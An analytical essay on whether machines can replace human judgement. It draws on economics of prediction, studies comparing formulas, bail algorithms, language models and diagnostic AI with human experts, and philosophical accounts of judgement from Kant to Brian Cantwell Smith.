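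Prat sees a related dilemma in how universities set targets for their leaders. A university can easily check whether an admissions director has brought in students with high grades, but grades may have little to do with what it ultimately wants. A broad goal such as academic reputation is closer to that but much harder to use in assessing anyone. He suggests that as prediction becomes cheaper, organisations should reward people more for judgement and less for prediction.

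### Goldfarb's position in 2026

By 2026 Goldfarb no longer treated judgement as something machines couldn't predict. In Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, he said that as machines learn to predict people's judgement, people "move up the stack" to higher-level choices.

Goldfarb credits Prat with the idea that machines could predict judgement, but it also appears in the economists' own companion paper. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that when a person overrules a machine because of a hidden downside, the decision becomes data the machine can learn from. After enough such decisions, the machine may learn when the downside arises and stop recommending the risky action, so prediction replaces judgement. They also consider designing machines to make more recommendations so that people reveal more of their judgement. They list three obstacles: workers may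 sabotage the training if they expect the machine to replace them, some events are too rare to learn from, and some people will keep their information private.

The limits Goldfarb gave in the interview were scarce data, changing tastes and unseen alternatives. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, said of the last one that "humans have that problem too". Goldfarb agreed and said this means a predictor needs a model of the world.

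Fradkin's reply also applies to scarce data. A hospital director facing a once-in-a-lifetime crisis has no more past examples than a machine does. Changing tastes are different, because a person can often notice the change directly, while a machine needs some sign of it. People's advantage may be short, though, since a man who has always ordered steak can simply tell his software that he has become a vegetarian.

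Seth Benzell, the other host, looked for a kind of judgement that isn't about payoffs. He suggested that people might be better than machines at choosing sensible concepts, and used an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "bleen" if it is green until 2029 and blue afterwards. Every observation before 2029 fits "green" and "bleen" equally well, so a machine might pick the wrong one. Goldfarb called that a failure of prediction. In his view, judgement means asking whether it would matter if the thing turned out to be bleen, and whether it is worth preparing for that. The same goes for financial crises, which people and machines may both be unable to foresee.

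Judgement therefore keeps a narrow but persistent role. Goldfarb gives the example of a system that is right 99.99% of the time. Even if people doing the same task are right only half the time, somebody still has to decide whether to act differently than if the system were right 99.9999% of the time. Goldfarb's deeper reason for expecting a human role is that, if machines exist to help people, people have to tell the machines what they want. But machines can also learn this by observing people. Goldfarb acknowledged that most goals include a lot that nobody states, and that a machine might or might not be able to infer it.

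### Choosing a vendor

Goldfarb's most detailed example of a higher-level choice is which company's AI to use. An organisation that buys a model also accepts the developer's decisions about what matters, such as how to balance helpfulness against caution. Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that choosing a vendor means delegating a lot of values to it. The customer must then decide how much to adjust the model, from adding a few restrictions to making every output fit its own priorities.

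Goldfarb advises companies to decide which results they want before they speak to any vendor, because otherwise the vendor will persuade them to want the results its product delivers. He described the head of AI at a large healthcare organisation, whose job five years earlier was to build tools. Now twenty or more vendors approach him every week, and he picks one or two. Benzell remarked that this sounded like a good job for an AI. Goldfarb replied that the man knows which decisions his colleagues want to keep, who has the power to resist a change, and who would be miserable about it but unable to resist. Goldfarb granted that an AI could learn all this in principle, but thought it was a long way off.

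This example is weaker evidence than it seems that people will keep moving up. The man mostly knows facts about his colleagues, the kind a system could learn from enough emails and meetings. He is also one person choosing tools that affect how thousands of others work. If judgement moves up in this way, fewer people may exercise it, each with more influence. Goldfarb similarly said that AI scales developers' judgement because they build it into their models, and that in the extreme a small number of companies would have extraordinary power.

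### Predicting a goal and setting one

Predicting what people want, even perfectly, is different from deciding what to aim for. Suppose a polling company could predict every vote in an election without error. It would know who was going to win, but the winner would still take office because people voted. If the prediction and the votes disagreed, the votes would determine the result.

Many goals are whatever the person with the standing to set them decides. If software predicts that a couple wants a quiet wedding but they say they want a big one, the software is wrong, or at least shouldn't book the smaller hall. Predicting people's goals accurately doesn't give software the standing to set them. Who has that standing by law, and who is responsible for the result, are separate questions.

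People can have the standing to decide and still be wrong. The couple may regret the big wedding, and the software may have been right about what they would enjoy. A bank's managers can set a target that ruins the bank. So a machine could become better than people at judging payoffs and still not be entitled to choose for them.

People can also delegate the choice to a machine. Someone who lets a streaming service pick the next film has set a goal (something enjoyable) and left the service to work out which film meets it. For most everyday decisions, people care about getting a good result, not about who worked out the payoffs, so machine judgement can replace theirs once it is accurate enough.

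### Preferences that form during the decision

*Prediction and Judgment* (Gans, 2018), a set of lecture slides, defines judgement as "determining the value of actions in a given state". "Determining" can mean either finding out a value or settling it. The formal model uses the first meaning. In its example, a family's payoff from a walk in hot weather is already either 10 or 0, and the family finds out which by thinking. If people sometimes settle what they value while deciding, then in those cases there is no value to find out beforehand.

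Psychologists have good evidence that people's preferences can depend on how they are asked. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the likelier prize when asked which bet they would rather play, but set a higher selling price on the bet with the larger prize. A model trained on their choices would rank the likelier prize higher, while one trained on their prices would rank the larger prize higher. Each could very accurately predict the kind of answer it was trained on. More data of either kind would not show which bet to give people, so someone would have to decide whether choices or prices should count.

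Other preferences take shape more slowly. A nurse who has been offered a management job may not know how much she values time with patients until she seriously considers giving it up. Suppose a system trained on thousands of similar decisions predicts an 80% chance that she will accept and be glad of it. The forecast is useful to her and may well be better than her own first guess, but it is about what she will want after she has thought it over. If she accepts just because of the forecast, she skips the thinking that would have formed the preference, and may find that she doesn't want the job.

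One could reply that a good enough system would predict all of her thinking, including the reasons that would persuade her. It could then show her those reasons, and she might recognise them as her own and save herself weeks of worry. The system would have done most of the judging, but if she read the reasons and still preferred to stay with her patients, it would be odd to insist that the forecast was right about what she wanted.

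Preferences that form during a decision can also be influenced, so Goldfarb tells companies to settle their aims before they meet a vendor. This is harder for a company that only works out what it wants by looking at what is on offer. Prediction systems can influence preferences without anyone intending it. If a hospital shows each nurse a forecast of whether she will take the job, some will take it because of the forecast, and the forecasts will then look more accurate than they would have been if the nurses had never seen them.

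## Judgement as assessing cases: machines compared with people

Doctors, judges and admissions officers spend much of their time assessing cases. The evidence comparing machines with experts at this task goes back decades, to long before anyone trained a neural network on hospital scans.

Researchers comparing machines with people need a standard for judging who is right. Some use what happened later, such as whether a released defendant came back to court, and a machine can beat every human by that standard. Others use another human's verdict, such as a senior doctor's opinion. They then count a machine as wrong whenever it disagrees with that verdict, even if the human made the mistake.

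### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those made by a formula or table from recorded facts about the same cases. The outcomes predicted included success in training, recovery from mental illness and return to crime. In all but one study, the formula or table did at least as well as the experts.

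The formulas didn't even have to be good. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. Dawes measured how closely different methods of rating applicants correlated with the ratings professors gave the students some years after admission. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

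| Method of rating applicants | Correlation with later ratings |
|---|---|
| The admissions committee's own ratings | 0.19 |
| A formula that predicts the committee's ratings | 0.25 |
| Test score, grades and quality of college, weighted equally | 0.48 |

As in Prat's example of admissions, the data cover only students whom the university admitted. The comparison still reflects badly on the committee, because adding up three numbers worked better than its discussions, and so did a formula that only imitated the committee.

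*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. The formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts in 6% to 16%. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had also interviewed the person.

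None of these formulas had anything like general cognition. So a machine can judge a particular kind of case better than an expert can, without having the broad abilities that the argument from prediction to general cognition requires.

### Bias and inconsistency

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein explain the success of formulas in *Noise* (2021). They divide the errors in a set of judgements into bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. For several judgements of one case,

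mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgements.

Suppose several doctors estimate how long the same patient will take to recover, and the true answer is 10 weeks. Their estimates average 8 weeks, with a standard deviation of 3. The bias is −2, so the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 4 + 9 = 13. If they all used a rule that gave 8 weeks, they would be just as biased, but the mean squared error would fall to 4.

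Experts' judgements of the same case vary a lot. In a US study that *Noise* discusses, 208 federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The average prison sentence was 7.0 years, and the average difference between two judges' sentences for the same defendant was 3.8 years. Some judges were harsher in general, while others were harsh only towards particular kinds of defendant. We can tell that some of the sentences were wrong without knowing the right ones, because at most one of two different sentences for the same defendant can be right.

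Inconsistency also explains why a formula that predicts a committee's ratings can be more accurate than the committee. The formula reflects how the members usually weigh grades and test scores, and leaves out the effects of tiredness, mood and the file they had just read. If those effects are mostly noise, removing them makes the ratings more accurate.

A formula can still be consistently wrong. If the rule for recovery times gave 6 weeks instead of 8, its squared error would be 16, worse than the doctors' 13. Meehl himself gave the standard example of what a formula can miss. A formula may predict correctly that a professor goes to the cinema every Friday, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. However, experts make such exceptions too often, for facts that seem important and turn out not to matter.

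### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether to jail the defendant until trial. New York law required judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant would not return to court. This makes bail a good test for comparing machines with judges, because we can check whether a released defendant came back.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records of 758,027 defendants whom New York City police arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to estimate each defendant's risk from age, current charge and criminal record. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final test.

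The judges treated many of the riskiest defendants as if they were safe. They released 48.5% of the 1% whom the model rated riskiest, and 56.3% of those people then failed to appear. The researchers estimated that choosing whom to jail by the model's ranking could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, the courts could jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances. (The paper uses "crime" as a shorthand for missed appearances in these estimates.)

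In both estimates, the model would release some defendants whom the judges jailed, so the identification problem arises again because nobody knows what those defendants would have done if released. The researchers assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But a judge also sees the defendant in the courtroom, perhaps with a supportive family or in an obvious rage. If judges use such signs well, the jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, and the estimates exaggerate the gains.

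The researchers therefore ran another test that avoids most of this problem. Cases went to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge releases 80. From the lenient judge's 90, the model selects the 10 it rates riskiest to be jailed as well. That leaves 80 released, the same number as the strict judge, and the outcome is on record for all of them. If 12 of the strict judge's 80 missed court and only 9 of the model's did, the model chose better. In the real data, the model chose better than the stricter judges.

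This test supports using the model to decide whom else to jail, but it can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges lock up. The larger estimates still depend on the assumption that people with similar records behave similarly.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and found that following its predictions would have worked better than the judges' actual decisions. Dawes found the same pattern in Oregon. This suggests that much of what judges picked up in the courtroom was noise. The researchers also considered whether judges were pursuing other aims, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups more equally. In their simulations, the model could reduce both racial disparities and every type of crime they measured.

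Other comparisons have been closer. US courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses over 130 variables, about more than a million defendants. Yet *Psychological AI* notes that it predicts reoffending no better than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment behind that claim and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they tried. The gap was especially wide when people didn't learn after each answer whether they had been right. Judges don't get immediate feedback either, so the original experiment, which gave it, probably overstated how well people judge.

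Judges in many US courts now see a risk score and can overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied whether overruling it helps, as measured by misconduct among released defendants. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less to dramatic events.

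Judged on risk alone, then, replacing judges' discretion with the score would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. A court would first have to find out which judges are the best. It would still have to decide how much risk justifies jail, which is a judgement of payoffs.

### Language models as judges

A bail decision is unusual because later events can show that it was a mistake. When an appeal court interprets a treaty or a contract, nothing that happens afterwards shows whether it was right, so researchers who test language models on such questions have to compare the models' answers with other people's answers or with their own reading of the law.

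In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, which varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the earlier experiment behaved like GPT-4o.

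Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited.

They followed this with a more ordinary dispute, about which state's law applies to a car accident. Sixty-one federal judges had already considered it. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* describes the design. In half the versions, the court was in Wyoming, where a firm rule requires the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others, it was in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that, on the researchers' reading, pointed to the state where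 both parties lived. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the results:

| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

A decision-maker who always applied the law of the accident state would score 50%, because that is right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota. The weaker models and the judges may therefore have missed the difference between the two states.

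Posner doesn't conclude that the best models would make better judges. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked the audience at an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argues that experienced judges depart from the rules when following them would be unjust. Models learn law from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and often leave out the real ones, so the models learn the rules but not when judges depart from them.

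The war crimes experiment fits this argument, but the car accident experiment fits it poorly. If the judges in the car accident experiment had departed from the law for the sake of justice, the more sympathetic party should have won more often, but sympathy made no significant difference to their decisions or to GPT-5's. Judges have some freedom under a loose standard like South Dakota's, but they also made mistakes under Wyoming's firm rule. Neither experiment measured whether departing from the law led to a better result. The experiments show that a model can replace a judge whose job is to apply a clear rule to agreed facts, but not how much of judging consists of this.

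Many legal questions have no clear rule. Courts often ask whether someone behaved as a reasonable person would, so ordinary people's opinions are a natural benchmark. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 language models with people on 25 questions of this kind. The models' answers broadly tracked people's, but they varied less and sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also favoured governments and companies more than people did. In the terms of *Noise*, the models had less noise and an extra bias. That bias would remain if twelve copies of the same model replaced a jury, whose members' different leanings may balance one another.

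People disagree so much about the ordinary meaning of words, such as whether a taco is a sandwich, that a model's answers can be far from the human average and still be about as close to it as a typical person's. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites data in which answers from three leading models of 2025 were 20 to 24 percentage points from the average human answer, while the typical person's were 21 to 23 points away.

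However, models aren't always consistent, a weakness Meehl's formulas never had. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal language were unstable and often differed from people's. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* describes a project that put more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that their answers changed over time. Even models that agree closely on one version of a question can change their answers when somebody rewords it, so each side in a lawsuit would have a reason to look for the wording that helps it.

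A lawyer who wants to know how a court will rule learns almost nothing from how thorough a model's explanation is. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), people scored models' reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 scored answers, the correlation between how comprehensive the reasoning was and whether the model correctly predicted the court's decision was only 0.08. Because predictions were checked against the court's own decisions, some of the "wrong" answers may have been legally defensible.

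Other tests in law have compared AI with professors. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which sixteen professors answered 40 questions about contract law, then compared answers without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* (University of Chicago Law School) reports that Eric Posner found a very high correlation between the grades he gave exams and those ChatGPT gave. These results suggest that models can already do some of a law teacher's assessing and explaining, at least to law teachers' satisfaction.

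### Predicting the Supreme Court

Some lawyers only need to know what a court will do. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case that the US Supreme Court heard and decided on the merits in the term that began in October 2025. It scored the models against the justices' votes, which are both human judgements and, for a lawyer with a client, real-world outcomes.

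The models predicted some aspects of the decisions with surprising accuracy. But much of their success with individual justices came from the usual alignment of conservatives and liberals, which anyone can use to predict votes without reading the case. If a justice votes with the same colleagues in 80% of cases, a forecaster who always predicts this will be right 80% of the time but will miss all the interesting cases, in which the justice votes differently from them.

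The models made this kind of mistake by predicting too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds. Stillwell and Harrington see a continuing role for human judgement here, but their summary includes no lawyers' forecasts of the same cases, so the result shows a weakness in the models without showing that people lack it. Developers have also released stronger models since.

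### An AI assistant in Pakistan's courts

Judges already use AI, mostly for research. In Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), 22.4% of US federal judges said they used it weekly or daily. The best evidence on how this affects a court's work comes from *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), which reports an experiment with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's total.

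The researchers built an assistant called JudgeGPT on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searches 129,235 Pakistani judgments and statutes and gives the model the ten most relevant passages, which it cites in footnotes. The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the assistant and training in how to use it, 180 to receive the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to take only the general course. All the judges continued to decide their own cases.

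Training greatly increased judges' use of JudgeGPT. Judges who received it logged in about 56 times more than the group without the assistant, while judges who took only the general course logged in about 10 times more. The judges used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and help with writing.

Court records cover whole districts, so the researchers compared districts with different shares of trained judges. In a district where about 20% of judges had the assistant and the training, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. This effect is surprisingly large because, if the other judges worked at their usual pace, the trained ones must have resolved about 30% more cases each, although they logged in to the assistant only once or twice a week. The estimate uses only one year of records after the training, so data from later years could change it.

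The number of cases resolved measures speed, not whether the verdicts were right. Appeals per 1,000 cases fell very slightly, which suggests the judges weren't rushing, but it may take years to learn how many verdicts higher courts reverse. The researchers also had GPT compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the training. GPT rated the later opinion better for 59% of judges with the assistant and training, and 42% of those without the assistant. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with GPT 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0%.

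JudgeGPT therefore seems to complement judges, as the economists would expect, by taking over some of the reading and drafting around a decision. Nobody compared its verdicts with the judges', so the trial doesn't show whether it could decide cases itself.

### Radiology and diagnosis

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that machines would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals instead hired more radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, had 55% more in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the reading of images, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

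But radiologists' employment is a poor measure of how accurately machines read images, so Hinton could be close to right about images even if he is wrong about jobs. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, as the economists' list of tasks showed, and doctors order more scans when scans become quicker to read.

A Swedish trial called MASAI provides some of the strongest evidence on that question. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, and only those with high scores went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. Radiologists still made every final decision, helped by the software's marks on suspicious areas.

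Results published in 2025 showed that radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm. The later results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, used a better measure, the number of women who received a cancer diagnosis between screenings after an all-clear. There were 1.55 such cases per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show that AI screening was no worse, and it did. For most women, the software had in effect replaced the second radiologist, but the first still read their scans.

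Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested diagnosis more generally in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the doctor or system had to ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. An answer was right if it matched the journal's published diagnosis. Their best system was right in 85.5% of the cases, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. However, the doctors couldn't consult colleagues, books or the internet, as they would have done with a baffling patient. None of the patients was healthy or had a common cold, so the test didn't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm.

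A study at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, covered 39,849 patient visits. Some clinicians had an OpenAI model that checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the model. But the groups showed no statistically significant difference in whether patients said they felt better. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so the study may have been too small to detect a benefit. Even so, the model's apparent benefit depended on whether doctors or patients judged the care.

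### Forecasting new events

Forecasting tournaments have an unusually clean yardstick. Entrants give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can have seen the answers, and everyone faces the same questions. On the website Metaculus, an entrant's score for an event that happens is based on

100 × (ln p − average of ln pᵢ)

where p is the entrant's probability and the pᵢ are the other entrants' probabilities. If everyone else says 60% and one person says 80%, that person gains 29 points if the event happens. If it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities of its not happening, 20% and 40%, and the person loses 69 points. Bold forecasts therefore pay only if they are right often enough.

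In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of human entrants. In 2026 an AI won the Cup. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that machines can handle only cases that closely resemble their training data, since questions about elections, wars and company results are often new in some respect.

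The format suits machines because points add up across questions and over the life of each question, so it helps to answer everything and to update whenever there is news. A person with a job can't do that. Luck also affects who comes first. But an organisation that wants forecasts benefits from wide coverage and frequent updates as much as from the quality of each forecast, and a machine could already replace most human forecasters in producing the probabilities. The organisation would still need someone to choose the questions and decide what to do about the answers.

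### People and machines together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created something, such as a text, tended to show gains.

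Two of the experiments show why:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying bird species | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The people who were good at identifying birds could also tell when the software was wrong. People judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, so they had no good basis for deciding when to overrule the software.

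Suppose a machine answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person overrules it on 20 of them. If the machine was right about 13 of those 20, the person is right about the other 7, and together they get 90 − 13 + 7 = 84 right. Overruling helps only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where the two disagree. A person can be a good judge overall and still fail this test, because the disagreements are few and unusual.

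*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* found that the ability to tell when a model will help is closely associated with the ability to forecast. So the people who most need a machine's advice may be the worst at using it. The bail judges fit this pattern too, since only a small minority of them made useful overrides.

Doctors have had similar trouble with language models. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and other doctors marked their reasoning. Those with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. Many of the doctors had little experience with such tools and may have used it as a search engine.

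Patients can fare even worse. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people in Britain had to decide what might be wrong in a described medical situation and where to seek help. Given the full description, language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who used the same models did so in only about a third of cases, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some didn't give the model enough information, and others ignored or misread its answers. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for information. But a high score on written cases doesn't guarantee good advice in a conversation, because somebody has to pick out the relevant facts before the model can assess them.

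The MASAI trial avoided this problem by dividing the work instead of asking a radiologist to weigh the software's assessment of every image. The software was good at identifying mammograms that were very unlikely to show cancer, so radiologists could spend more time on the rest. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) recommended a similar division in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment, radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, and seeing those predictions didn't improve their performance on average. It was therefore usually better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to both.

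The best division of work between people and machines may change, because people can lose skills they stop practising. A 2025 study in Polish clinics measured how often experienced doctors found precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. A few months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may explain the drop. If the effect is real, machines will look better when compared with people who rely on them, partly because those people have become less skilled.

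## Judgement as commitment and responsibility

A machine that assesses cases more accurately than a doctor or a judge may still be unable to stand behind its verdicts. Responsible judgement requires commitment to a verdict and accountability for it. Philosophers have mostly argued about commitment, while courts and legislatures have dealt with accountability.

### Where rules run out

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant defined judgement as the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a general rule, and argued that it can't consist entirely of following rules. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park and someone arrives on a mobility scooter. The warden has to decide whether a scooter is a vehicle. The council could add a rule that a vehicle is anything with a motor, but then she must decide whether the ban covers a child's battery-powered car. A third rule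 would have its own doubtful cases. If applying a rule always required a further rule, nobody could ever apply one, so at some point the warden has to recognise that a case fits without using another rule.

Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but can't learn as a set of instructions. A doctor or judge may know all the rules and still apply them badly because they lack talent or experience with real cases.

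Early AI programs had a version of this problem. A program could apply the rule "no motor vehicles" without error, but only after a person had used judgement to decide whether the thing at the gate was a motor vehicle and typed in the answer.

Kant's regress argument doesn't seem to apply to a trained network. Nobody writes down for a spam filter what counts as spam. It learns from examples, which is also how Kant thought people sharpen their judgement. Even if the filter's weights and formula amount to a rule, the regress affects only rules that leave doubt about how to apply them, and adding up numbers leaves none. A person's recognition of a vehicle presumably ends in something similar, with nerve cells responding automatically. Kant's argument therefore counts only against judgement by written instructions, and gives no reason to think that a trained network can't judge.

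It doesn't show that a network judges well either. The training examples fit many ways of treating a new case, and a network will give an answer about the memorial truck whether or not that answer is sensible. The warden treats her answer as something that could be mistaken. She ought to reconsider it if the scooter's rider points out that the council passed the ban to keep the paths quiet. The philosopher Robert Brandom makes this central to his reading of Kant, in which judging something means taking responsibility for it.

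### Decisions that computers ought not to make

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created the chatbot ELIZA in 1966, was disturbed when users believed it was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might sometimes get them right. But he argued that people ought not to give them such tasks, because computers would always decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). He added that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom.

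Unlike the point about wisdom, the point about bases might not depend on the state of the technology. In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a puzzle that shows how an accurate verdict can have an unacceptable basis. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid, and there were no tickets to show who did, so a spectator picked at random is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in. Civil courts usually decide for the side that is more likely to be right, yet few people think the organiser should win a case against that spectator. If 990 people had sneaked in, verdicts against all thousand would be 99% accurate, but ten honest people would lose because of what others did.

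This supports Weizenbaum's position where a machine is used to judge individuals by group statistics. But it counts equally against a human judge who relies on the same figures, and a machine can also use evidence about an individual, such as a witness statement. The objection is to judging individuals by group statistics, so it doesn't justify keeping all legal decisions from computers.

Another reason to keep human judgement is that people may care how a decision is made as well as whether it is right. The philosopher John Tasioulas defends an approach to the ethics of AI that stresses procedures as well as outcomes. A prisoner asking for parole may want to address a person who could be persuaded, even if a formula would give the same answer. Berry also treats the limits of computing as partly ethical, since a society can decide that some problems are unsuitable for computers even if computers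 could solve them. Anyone who makes this argument has to show what the human procedure adds in each kind of case, because it may also add delay, prejudice and expense.

### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith tried to specify what machines lack. He distinguished judgement from reckoning, which is manipulating representations, such as words, numbers or images, without understanding what they are about. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, he described judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By "dispassionate" he meant fair and open-minded, so someone can be dispassionate and still care a great deal.

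He required a judge to be concerned with the world itself as well as with descriptions of it, and to defer to the world when the two conflict. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined a cup of coffee appearing to leap two inches into the air. He wouldn't believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had knocked his desk or that an earthquake had started, and he would try to correct the mistake.

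*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes a harder example from the book. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but a trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts, so the file goes to the wrong stick. A person might fall for the trick too, but Smith objects that the computer can't even distinguish between that particular stick and whatever happens to be in the slot.

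A judge must also be able to question its own categories and instructions. Smith said this is why we leave children in the care of adults. A child could follow every instruction and still let a catastrophe happen, because no list of instructions covers everything that matters. Finally, the judge must have something at stake and care whether it is right, or "give a damn", a phrase Smith took from the philosopher John Haugeland.

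Smith thought that machine learning was an advance over rule-based AI because it doesn't need people to divide the world into distinct objects first. A network that analyses X-rays can represent a tumour's density, contrast and shape instead of reducing it to a label. But he argued that people still have to interpret the output as being about the patient, while the network only turns one representation into another and nothing matters to it. He saw no existing or proposed approach to AI that would produce judgement, though he didn't claim that only humans could ever have it.

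The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* that this is still true. Chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires, but she thinks they have no self that could have anything at stake.

### Whether behaviour could show commitment

Some of Smith's requirements are abilities that researchers can test. They could give a system an impossible sensor reading and see whether it accepts the reading or checks the sensor. Aircraft software already does a simple version of this when it compares several speed sensors and ignores one that disagrees. A language model with suitable tools might read the serial number of a USB stick, or ask who had been near the computer. If it did such things reliably in unfamiliar situations, it would be hard to argue that it couldn't distinguish an object from a description of it.

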